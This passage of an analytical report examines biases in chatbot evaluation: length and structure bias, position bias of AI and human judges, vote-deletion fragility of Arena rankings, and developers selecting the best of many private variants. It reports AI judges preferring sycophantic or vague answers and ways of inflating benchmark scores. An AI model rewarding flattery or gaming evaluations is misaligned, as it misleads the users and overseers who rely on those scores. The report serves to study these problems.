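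The French data are consistent with Arena's finding that length dominates. Length had the largest coefficient until Zilinskas and colleagues added language measures to the regression. In the full regression, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8%. That regression included a measure of vocabulary that falls automatically as a text gets longer, so it absorbed some of length's association with winning. Zilinskas and colleagues also measured absolute differences, not the relative differences used by Arena.

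Extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning a vote among short answers, but only 6% higher odds among long ones. This could be because the first extra sentences fill gaps in an incomplete answer and later ones add little, or because voters dislike answers that look too short.

The appeal of bold text seemed more superficial. It raised a response's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3% when they had continued the conversation. People who read more may rely less on emphasis, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

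### Splitting a win rate into two parts

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger defence of length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whatever makes an answer trustworthy, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. On this account, length helps an answer win comparisons only by adding information.

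The experiments appear in more detail in a preprint of the paper, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024). GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions, and GPT-4 also judged the results against its normal answers:

- Detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones.
- A normal answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won, although it was three times as long.
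- Answers that GPT-4 had made illogical, biased or toxic on purpose lost heavily, even at about the same length as the normal ones.

The pasted answers are the most informative case because they add length but no information, and they rule out a judge that simply counts words. However, nobody pads an answer by repeating it word for word, and a judge that detects such repetition may still reward a paragraph of plausible generalities.

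The measure of information is also questionable. Hu and colleagues use conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. An invented statistic is as unpredictable as a real one, so it counts as equally informative. Under the theory, its falsehood should make the answer less desirable, but this happens only if the judge notices it, and people who evaluated confident or persuasive answers in other studies often did not. Finally, the judge in these experiments was GPT-4, so the results explain an AI's verdicts better than those of Arena's voters.

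Hu and colleagues propose a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length so that a model can't gain by writing more than its opponent. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the length suits the question, so a 600-word answer about the actor with the Doberman would be compared with a 600-word reference and could win.

### Changing one feature of the same answer

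Regressions compare answers that differ in many ways at once. An experimenter can instead take one answer, change a single feature and ask which version people prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature they took 100 questions, many of them from Arena, and made the pairs in two steps:

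1. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer and changing "nothing else".
2. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again.

They compared the two rewrites with each other and discarded the original. GPT-4o had edited both versions, so any general change its editing makes to a text should affect both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models judged the same pairs.

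| Feature added | Pairs in which people preferred that version | Pairs in which reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | about 90% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | well below the models' rate | about 61% |

People preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of about 90 usable pairs. The 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 44%, so their dislike of padding is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that long answers do better on Arena at least partly because of what the extra words contain. Alternatively, these judges may have read more carefully than Arena's voters. They were screened online workers who had to justify every choice in writing, and a voter who skims may well take length as a sign of effort.

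The rewrites also changed some of the content. In the paper's example, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that adds a recommendation of 30 minutes of activity a day and a mention of cortisol. The longer version also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". People may have disliked the stilted prose more than the length.

Structure had the opposite result. In the experiment, people preferred the structured version about nine times out of ten when the content stayed roughly the same, but lists, headers and bold text have tiny coefficients in Arena's regression. Both findings can hold because Arena's coefficients describe one more list or header in answers that mostly have some already, while the experiment compared structured answers with plain ones. A list can make an answer easier to use whether or not the answer is correct.

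Reward models are trained on human choices, yet they favored length and jargon much more than the people in this experiment did. To find the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54% of the time. This slight preference could arise because experts' answers tend to be both better and more technical. The data don't record why people chose an answer, so a model trained on them may learn to reward jargon itself. A β estimated from votes may likewise reflect a style's correlation with quality rather than a preference for the style.

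The experiment checks the assumption behind style control but doesn't correct any ranking. People do respond to structure itself. For length, the effect had the opposite sign from the one in Arena's regression. The experiment covers only single questions in English, with about 100 pairs per feature, and the paper's own authors judged vagueness because the questions were technical.

### The same correction for AI judges

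AI judges need a correction for length at least as much as people do. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test from 2023, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. Developers could therefore raise a model's score by making its answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

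Their correction, published a few months before Arena's and cited by it, also uses a regression. The log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer are the sum of three terms:

- the model's strength relative to the baseline
- a length term, φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)
- a term for how hard the instruction is for the baseline

The tanh function flattens out for large values, so going from long to very long changes the length term little. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set this term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result still behaves like a win rate, and a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%. Unlike Arena, they estimate a separate φ for each model, so adding a model to the list doesn't change the other models' scores.

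With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. Models that gave short answers gained the most. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. The remaining gap for concise answers could be leftover bias, or it could be fair, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

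Adjusting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could truncate a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The short answers would lose, but the regression might attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by slightly penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model and only then to length.

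With the length correction, the test's reported correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking included the effect of length on votes. The corrected judge agreed more closely with human votes, which is useful for predicting a model's Arena rank. But the comparison has no expert labels, so it can't show that the judge became better at recognising good answers.

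The correction also adjusts only for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three leading models of early 2025 as judges. The models preferred the sycophantic version of an answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people, and they favoured vague answers far more than people did. Adjusting for length would not remove these preferences. Neither this method nor Arena's style control checks whether an answer is true.

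## The order in which two answers are shown

Judges can also favour an answer because it is shown first or second. This position bias is easier to test than a preference for longer answers, because an evaluator can swap two answers without changing their text. In an order-swap test, a judge compares the same pair twice, once in each order, and the evaluator counts how often the verdict changes.

A judge who sees the same pair in both orders and picks the first answer shown each time has chosen two different answers. The cause could be position bias, or it could be noise if the judge was unsure. Noise alone makes a judge pick the first slot twice about as often as the second slot twice, while position bias makes one of these more common. A noisy judge will also change some verdicts when shown the same pair again in the same order.

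### Swap tests on AI judges

Zheng and colleagues ran this test on AI judges in their 2023 MT-Bench paper. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites a position bias of 25% to 75% for the GPT-4 and Claude judges in the MT-Bench paper.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) also repeated comparisons without swapping the answers, using nine models. When one version of GPT-4 judged the same MT-Bench comparisons three times, 97% of its verdicts matched its majority verdict, so any two runs agreed about 94% of the time. After a swap, it kept only 82% of its verdicts. For the small model Claude 3 Haiku, the corresponding figures were about 78% and 57%. The repeat test covered few questions, but the gaps suggest that order caused many of the changes seen after a swap.

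Shi and colleagues also found that verdicts changed more often when the two answers were close in quality. This is plausible, since a small bias is more likely to change the verdict when the answers are close, but their method partly produces the result. They inferred the quality gap from the judges' verdicts and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so inconsistency made two answers look close.

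Three studies from 2026 give more recent figures. Jha tested three open-weight judges on MultiPref, presenting each pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports on four judges, each tested on 1,200 swapped pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues tested twelve judges in seven languages on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness.

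| Study | AI judge | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Jha | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | GPT-OSS-120b | 24% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| | Average of all twelve | 35.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the judges of summaries had to name a winner, whereas Mikhailov and colleagues allowed ties and counted a switch between a tie and a winner as a change. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 picked the same slot in both orders in only 3% to 7% of cases. These models date from 2025, so today's leading models may do better.

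Jha describes a verdict based on showing the answers in only one order as close to a coin flip on this task. That is fair for the judge that contradicted itself 44.6% of the time, since choosing by coin flip would produce contradictions half the time, but it is too harsh for the other two judges.

The direction of the bias depends on the judge. The twelve judges in PRIMEAPE picked the first slot twice in 15.0% of cases and the second slot twice in 4.2%, but GPT-5 favoured the second. Most of the AI judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, also favoured the second, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. A correction that works for one judge could therefore increase another's bias.

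Some studies report only a judge's net lean toward one slot, but a judge with little lean can still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen3-32B had almost no lean, yet 32% of its verdicts changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far each judge's share of first-slot wins departs from 50%. Across 21 judges, this gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

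### Thinner evidence on people

There is much less direct evidence on people than on AI judges, and the figures for AI judges can't be used in its place. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 75 crowdworkers each judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders. On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, compared with 32% for the AI judge Vicuna and about 25% for random choice.

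Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less biased than the average AI judge. But the 20% covers only the more common of two patterns, choosing the first slot both times or choosing the second slot both times. Without the figure for the other pattern, nobody can tell how much of the 20% is position bias and how much is noise. The workers also saw both versions of a pair within one batch of 30, so some may have remembered their earlier choice.

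In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators had also scored each answer's helpfulness, and the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, which is almost the same gap. That fits the explanation about stronger models, but the annotators saw both answers when they scored them, so the order could have affected the scores too.

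By contrast, the human annotators in PRIMEAPE chose answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements, excluding ties, on every criterion except safety. This is evidence of position bias only if the A answers were no better on average than the B answers.

The largest effect by far comes from a study of programmers at work. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, a code editor extension that suggests two ways to continue the user's code, one above the other. They randomised the order and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who accepted the upper suggestion 86% of the time. Users pressed one key to accept the upper suggestion and a two-key combination to accept the lower one.

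Chi and colleagues doubt that users were pressing the easier key by reflex, because they took a median of six seconds to accept the upper suggestion. But six seconds is also long enough to read one suggestion, find it usable and ignore the other. Users took nine seconds to choose the lower suggestion, and longer still when the two were similar. Similarity did not delay their choice of the upper one, which suggests that many people who accepted it never compared the two. For this reason, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) later kept only the votes for the second suggestion. Arena voters may behave quite differently, because they come to the site to compare answers.

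Arena corrects for position in battles inside ordinary chats, which implies that position has some effect on its voters too. Counting left and right wins in its released data would measure the net preference for one side in its main format, but not how many individual votes depend on the order.

People sometimes change their preference when they judge the same pair twice, even without a swap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The study reports no swap, so these changes measure noise. A swap test on the same people could therefore find that a third of their verdicts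 changed even if position had no effect.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed the two answers in reverse order when people judged a pair a second time, and no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. However, the participants were rating how similar the answers were rather than which was better, and two answers are equally similar in either order.

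### What random order does to a win rate

Suppose model A has a true advantage over model B of 0.4 in log-odds, and whichever answer is shown first gains 0.5. When A comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.9, a win rate of 71.1%. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.1, a win rate of 47.5%. If the order is random, A wins 59.3% of the time on average, close to the 59.9% it would win without any position effect. Its measured lead shrinks only from 69 rating points to 65.

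Random placement moves the expected win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the better model still comes out ahead with enough votes. Individual votes remain unreliable, because the same voter has either a 71% or a 47.5% chance of choosing A's answer, depending on where it appears. This matters to anyone who uses the votes one by one, for example to train a reward model or to check them against expert labels.

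A stronger position effect shrinks the measured lead more. If the 86% in Copilot Arena came entirely from position, being shown first would add about 1.8 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. A's true win rate of 59.9% would then appear as 54.9%, and its rating lead would fall from 69 points to 34. It would take about four times as many votes to establish that A was ahead.

### Remedies and their costs

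The table applies several methods to the first example, in which the true win rate is 59.9%.

| Method | Judgements per pair | A's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 71.1% |
| Random sides | 1 | 59.3% |
| Both orders, conflicting verdicts count as ties | 2 | 59.3% |
| Both orders, conflicting verdicts dropped | 2 | 69.0% |
| Random sides, with a position term in the rating formula | 1 | 59.9% |

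Counting conflicts as ties gives the same expected win rate as random sides, because a tie is worth half a win. Dropping them exaggerates A's lead, because it removes many of the pairs that B won in one of the two orders. (The 69.0% assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent.)

Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on order, but it doubles the number of verdicts needed. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) counts a win only if both orders agree, so it needed 1,000 AI verdicts for 500 items. With human judges, a further problem is that they may remember the pair when they see it again.

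The resulting ties can make systems look nearly equal when the judge was merely inconsistent. In *HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video with sound, one AI judge contradicted itself on 39% of 5,880 comparisons of how well systems had completed a task. The benchmark counts these conflicts as ties but also reports them separately, so readers can see how many ties came from inconsistency.

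Ties also count against a judge when one answer is clearly right. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the study of the same title by Shi and colleagues, reports that judging both orders lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is unambiguously better. Accuracy fell because the method discarded correct verdicts when the two orders disagreed. Some of the lost accuracy was luck, though, since the judge had found the right answer in only one of the two orders.

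If a judge returns a score instead of a choice, researchers can separate the effect of content from the effect of order exactly. When a positive score means that the first answer is better, half the difference between the scores in the two orders is the part that depends on content, and half their sum is the part that depends on order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) uses this calculation to explain a faulty test. The researchers had trained an evaluator with the answers in random order but tested it with the preferred answer always first, so its bias towards the first answer was counted as accuracy. When they put the preferred answer second, the evaluator was right only 19.2% of the time.

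A position term in the rating formula removes the need to judge every pair twice, once in each order. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining AI verdicts with human preferences, estimates a separate order effect for each AI judge. It remained stable when the researchers swapped the answer order in only 5% of the comparisons, and when they added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. Such a term corrects the ratings but doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

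In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models used as AI judges chose the second answer about 61% of the time. Telling them to avoid position bias raised the second answer's share by more than five points when the answers were labeled (A) and (B). Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by four to seven points.

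### Scoring each answer separately first

An evaluator can avoid order effects by having the judge score one answer at a time. This may also reduce other biases. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that AI judges' preferences for long answers and an authoritative tone were stronger when the judges compared two answers directly. A judge that sees both answers can easily base its choice on a superficial difference.

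PRePair, a proposed remedy, has the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This improved results on LLMBar, which includes answers that look good but are wrong. On MT-Bench, PRePair also did better than scoring each answer in isolation, so the comparison still helped. The extra reasoning requires more computation for each verdict, and the final comparison still presents the answers in a particular order.

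Scoring answers separately also has weaknesses. When Padolsey asked AI judges how sexist a text was, the same item averaged 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale of letters from A to E. Scores can also miss differences that a comparison reveals. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had received the same helpfulness score.

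## How few votes can change the leader of a ranking

Even if voters ignored position, length and tone, a ranking could put the wrong model first, because the leading models win almost equally often. In the last week of November 2026, the top ten models in Arena's text ranking were within 26 points of each other, so the rating formula predicts that the first would beat the tenth only 53.7% of the time. IT之家 reported the ratings with their 95% intervals:

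| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Votes | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1517–1537 | 4,255 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1515–1525 | 28,856 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 1504–1520 | 5,611 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 | 1506–1518 | 17,102 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 18,959 | 3 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 1500–1506 | 84,109 | 3 |
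| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | 1497–1505 | 64,030 | 4 |

The last column shows the result of applying Arena's rule for ties to these rounded figures. Four models tie for first place, because no other model's interval lies entirely above theirs.

Treating two models as tied whenever their intervals overlap will miss some real differences. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Carbon leads Argon by 7 ± 11 points, so the two could easily be equal. It leads Muse Wonder by 15 ± 12, which is unlikely to be chance, even though their intervals overlap by a point. Requiring intervals not to overlap is still useful in a ranking of more than 400 models, where many pairs would look different by luck alone.

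### How many votes a two-point gap needs

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 are three places and two points apart. With a two-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 50.29% of direct votes between the two. The 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half is 0.98/√n, where n is the number of those votes, so shrinking the margin to 0.29 percentage points takes about 116,000 votes. Even then, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 50%, because the measured win rate is as likely to fall below 50.29% as above it. An 80% chance takes about 237,000 votes. For Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon, a 50% chance of detection takes about 9,500 votes and an 80% chance takes about 19,000.

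No pair of models gets close to 237,000 direct votes. By 22 November, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 text votes on 427 models, an average of about 100 for each possible pair. The ratings therefore depend mostly on how models did against shared opponents. This uses the votes efficiently but relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that one number per model predicts every match-up.

New votes don't always go to the models with the least certain scores. Carbon, the leader, had the widest interval in the top ten, and it wasn't narrowing. IT之家 had listed Carbon with 4,262 votes a week earlier, seven more than in the later table, while Argon gained 1,663 votes over the same week.

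### Searching for the votes that decide first place

An interval describes how much a rating would vary if Arena drew a new random sample of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how few votes would have to be deleted to change the leader. This is a worst-case test because the deleted votes are chosen for their effect on the ranking. The deletions are hypothetical, and the test doesn't require anyone to cast a false vote.

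Trying every combination is impossible. The Chatbot Arena dataset they used has 57,477 votes, which makes 1.65 billion ways to delete just two, and each would require a new set of ratings. Their method takes a shortcut:

1. Fit the ratings to all the votes, with a weight of 1 on each vote.
2. For each vote, calculate how quickly the gap between two models would change if that vote's weight fell slightly below 1. This is the vote's influence on the gap.
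3. Assume that the effect continues in a straight line until the weight reaches 0, and that the effects of several deletions simply add up. This is a first-order approximation. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most.
4. Delete the selected votes, fit the ratings again exactly, and check whether the order has really reversed.

Surprising results have the most influence on a model's rating. Suppose the ratings give a strong model a 97% chance of beating a weak one. If the strong model loses, the result differs from the prediction by 0.97, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.03 for a win over the weak one. Other things being equal, deleting the upset raises the strong model's rating about twice as much as deleting the loss to an equal. Each vote also has more influence when a model has few votes.

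Because of the exact refit, every reversal that Huang and colleagues report is real. The approximation may still miss a smaller set of votes that would have caused the same reversal, so their counts are upper limits on the minimum number needed.

| Data | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
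| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were successive versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The second-ranked version had lost one battle to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Without those two losses, it would have ranked first.

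### What the deletions add to an interval

The Chatbot Arena result mostly shows that two versions of the same model were tied. Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random, which lets us estimate how close the two were. Deleting a random 1% of the votes should typically move the gap between two ratings by about a tenth of its standard error. Doing so changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, which implies a gap of only about 7% of a standard error. A lead needs to be roughly two standard errors wide before a 95% interval on the difference excludes a tie, so a reader who knew the interval would already have known not to trust the order.

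Large datasets also contribute to the tiny percentages. Suppose model A beats model B in 5,100 of 10,000 votes. A is two standard errors ahead of an even split, and deleting 200 of its wins, or 2% of the data, would produce a tie. If A instead wins 501,000 of a million votes, the statistical evidence for its lead is equally strong, but deleting 2,000 of its wins, or 0.2% of the data, would produce a tie.

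On a platform with hundreds of models, most votes have little to do with the top two, which makes the percentage smaller still. A rough calculation suggests that deleting about 85 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins against similarly strong models would erase its seven-point lead over Argon. Those 85 votes are 2% of Carbon's votes but only 0.0009% of all text votes on Arena. The lead in the November ranking is far better established than the one in the study, but the second percentage makes it look even more fragile.

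Huang and colleagues reply that intervals and worst-case deletion measure different things. They repeated the test with Arena's interval-based ranks, in which several models can share first place, and found that deleting 29 of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes still changed the top group. This is not very surprising, because any rule with a cutoff will leave some model just short of it, and a few votes can move that model across.

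The method is more useful for showing which votes matter. If a ranking depended on 30 votes by one person, a list of the most influential votes could reveal it, but an ordinary confidence interval wouldn't, because it treats votes as independent. In the Chatbot Arena case, an AI judge found both decisive votes untypical of what users would prefer. That is a reason to read the votes but not to delete them, since a weak model sometimes does write the better answer. Deleting only the upsets that hurt one model would also bias the ranking in its favour.

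MT-Bench was the most stable of the AI rankings, and Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and carefully written questions probably explain this. The evidence for the experts' role is weak, because MT-Bench was also more stable than any of the crowd-voted arenas when an AI did the judging. MT-Bench compares only six models, so a close contest for first place is less likely than among dozens. It also has few votes, so each deleted vote is a larger percentage of the total. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more fragile when the scores are closer. For the same reason, basketball ratings fitted to more than 100,000 games were almost as fragile as the Chatbot Arena ranking, even though the results of those games didn't depend on crowd votes.

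### Careless votes in the middle of the table

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025), Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested how careless votes affect a ranking. They took about 55,000 public votes on 64 Arena models and treated them as correct. They then replaced some with random verdicts and recalculated the ranking for three models.

When researchers replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. When they replaced 5%, Llama-2-13B fell to 41st instead. Random votes shrink the gaps between models but favour no model on average, so these changes look like chance effects of which votes the researchers replaced. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so each had few votes, and none was near the top. The experiment shows that middle ranks in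 a small dataset are unreliable, but not that careless voters would change today's leader.

Hostile votes are different because they all push in one direction. When 10% of the votes were cast to favour the model under test, Llama-2-7B rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7B from 36th to 29th. At Arena's present size, 10% would be more than 900,000 votes. Other researchers have found that far fewer coordinated votes can change the top rankings. Platforms try to prevent this with bot detection, voting limits and checks for unusual patterns.

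Discarding votes that disagree with other people's would remove many honest votes along with the careless ones, because even careful judges can disagree widely. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving four computer science undergraduates clear instructions and unlimited time to compare answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students judged five aspects of writing, including reasoning and organisation. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across model pairs and aspects. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about single answers may still agree about which models are better. But few visitors cast enough votes to produce a ranking of their own.

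### The best of 27 scores

Noise can also favour a developer even when nobody votes badly. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model under different names and publishes only the highest score. The copies have the same true rating, so their scores differ only by sampling error, and the published score is the one with the most favourable error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 scores will on average be two standard errors too high. The table converts this into rating points for scores with an interval of ± 10, or a standard error of about 5.

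| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

Ten extra points would have lifted Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth to third in the November table. The published interval doesn't account for this error, because Arena calculates it as if the model had been the only one tested.

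*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew wide attention to this problem in 2025. Its researchers collected random Arena battles from January to March of that year and identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Meta was preparing to release Llama 4, whose advertised Arena score came from a version that people could not download. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

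To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in Arena's ranking for models that can read images. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so their scores did not differ beyond statistical noise. That is correct, since the difference is 17 points with a margin of about 30. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could see both scores and publish only the higher one would have gained four places from noise alone.

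### How much of the gain is luck

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation of testing several variants, but gives conflicting figures for how much this raised the best score: about 100 points with 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees well with the table for identical variants.

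Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points and the sampling error is also 5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the best of 27 will score about 14 points above the average. On average, half of those points reflect a better model and half are luck. Without the scores of all the variants, an outsider can't tell how much of a real gain is luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* therefore recommends that Arena publish every score, including those of unreleased variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

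Arena considers the genuine part a benefit, because testing helps developers find and release their best models. It argues that votes from new users after the release remove the lucky part. They do, but only gradually if Arena combines them with the old votes. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be nearly 7 points after another 2,000. Arena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A developer who tested exactly 10 would avoid the label despite an average excess of 8 points.

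A stricter remedy would be to rate a released model only on votes cast after its release. Arena's software can apply such a cutoff. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four of its rankings, but not in the text ranking, using only votes cast since the start of that month. It did not publicly explain why.

Neither remedy removes bias. If voters like long answers or flattery, a developer who picks the most popular of 27 variants will tend to pick a long-winded or flattering one, and new voters with the same tastes will confirm its score.

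Selection affects public rankings even without private tests. When several models are close, the one in first place has probably had some luck, especially if it has few votes. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead in September with 1509 points, Gemini 4 Argon overtook it days later with 1525, and Carbon followed in October with 1528. By the end of November, their scores had fallen by two, five and one points respectively. IT之家 reported that Qwen 3.8 Max entered the ranking in early August in fifth place with 1496 points. By late November it was 26th with 1484. Newer models account for much of its fall in rank but don't by themselves explain the lost points. Scores could also have fallen because the voters or prompts changed, but early leaders would tend to lose points even if nothing had changed.

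### Who gets the votes

Private variants also give developers data. Every battle sends a user's prompt to a developer's model, so a company learns more about what Arena's users ask if it has more models on Arena or its models appear more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

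Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It also complained that the critics had credited open models with only 8.8% of the data, when by its count the share was 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the critics counted fully open-source models separately from models that share only their weights. In the May 2025 version of their paper, fully open-source models had 8.9% of the data and the two groups together had 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

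It is harder to establish whether the extra data helps a model win votes. The critics trained a model on the same total amount of data each time but raised the share from Arena from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result can't be converted into a gain in the human ranking. The objection is fair, but the results fit the explanation that the data taught the model to suit Arena in particular. If so, extra battles would narrow the interval around a model's score while helping its developer raise that score in ways that don't carry over to other work.

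## Fact-checking the answers that win votes

Votes don't always reflect whether an answer is true, so in July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines them with automated fact-checks. It is off by default, but visitors can switch it on for text and search. The fact-checks test for errors directly, unlike style control, which adjusts for features that might distract voters from them.

### From claims to a rating

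Arena produces the ranking in five steps:

1. Choose a random sample of battles.
2. Extract the claims in both answers that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. The age of the US president qualifies. An opinion about the president's performance does not, and neither does a detail in a made-up story.
3. Have search agents, language models that look up evidence online, estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Arena calibrates these estimates on a set of human-verified claims, so that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should really be true.
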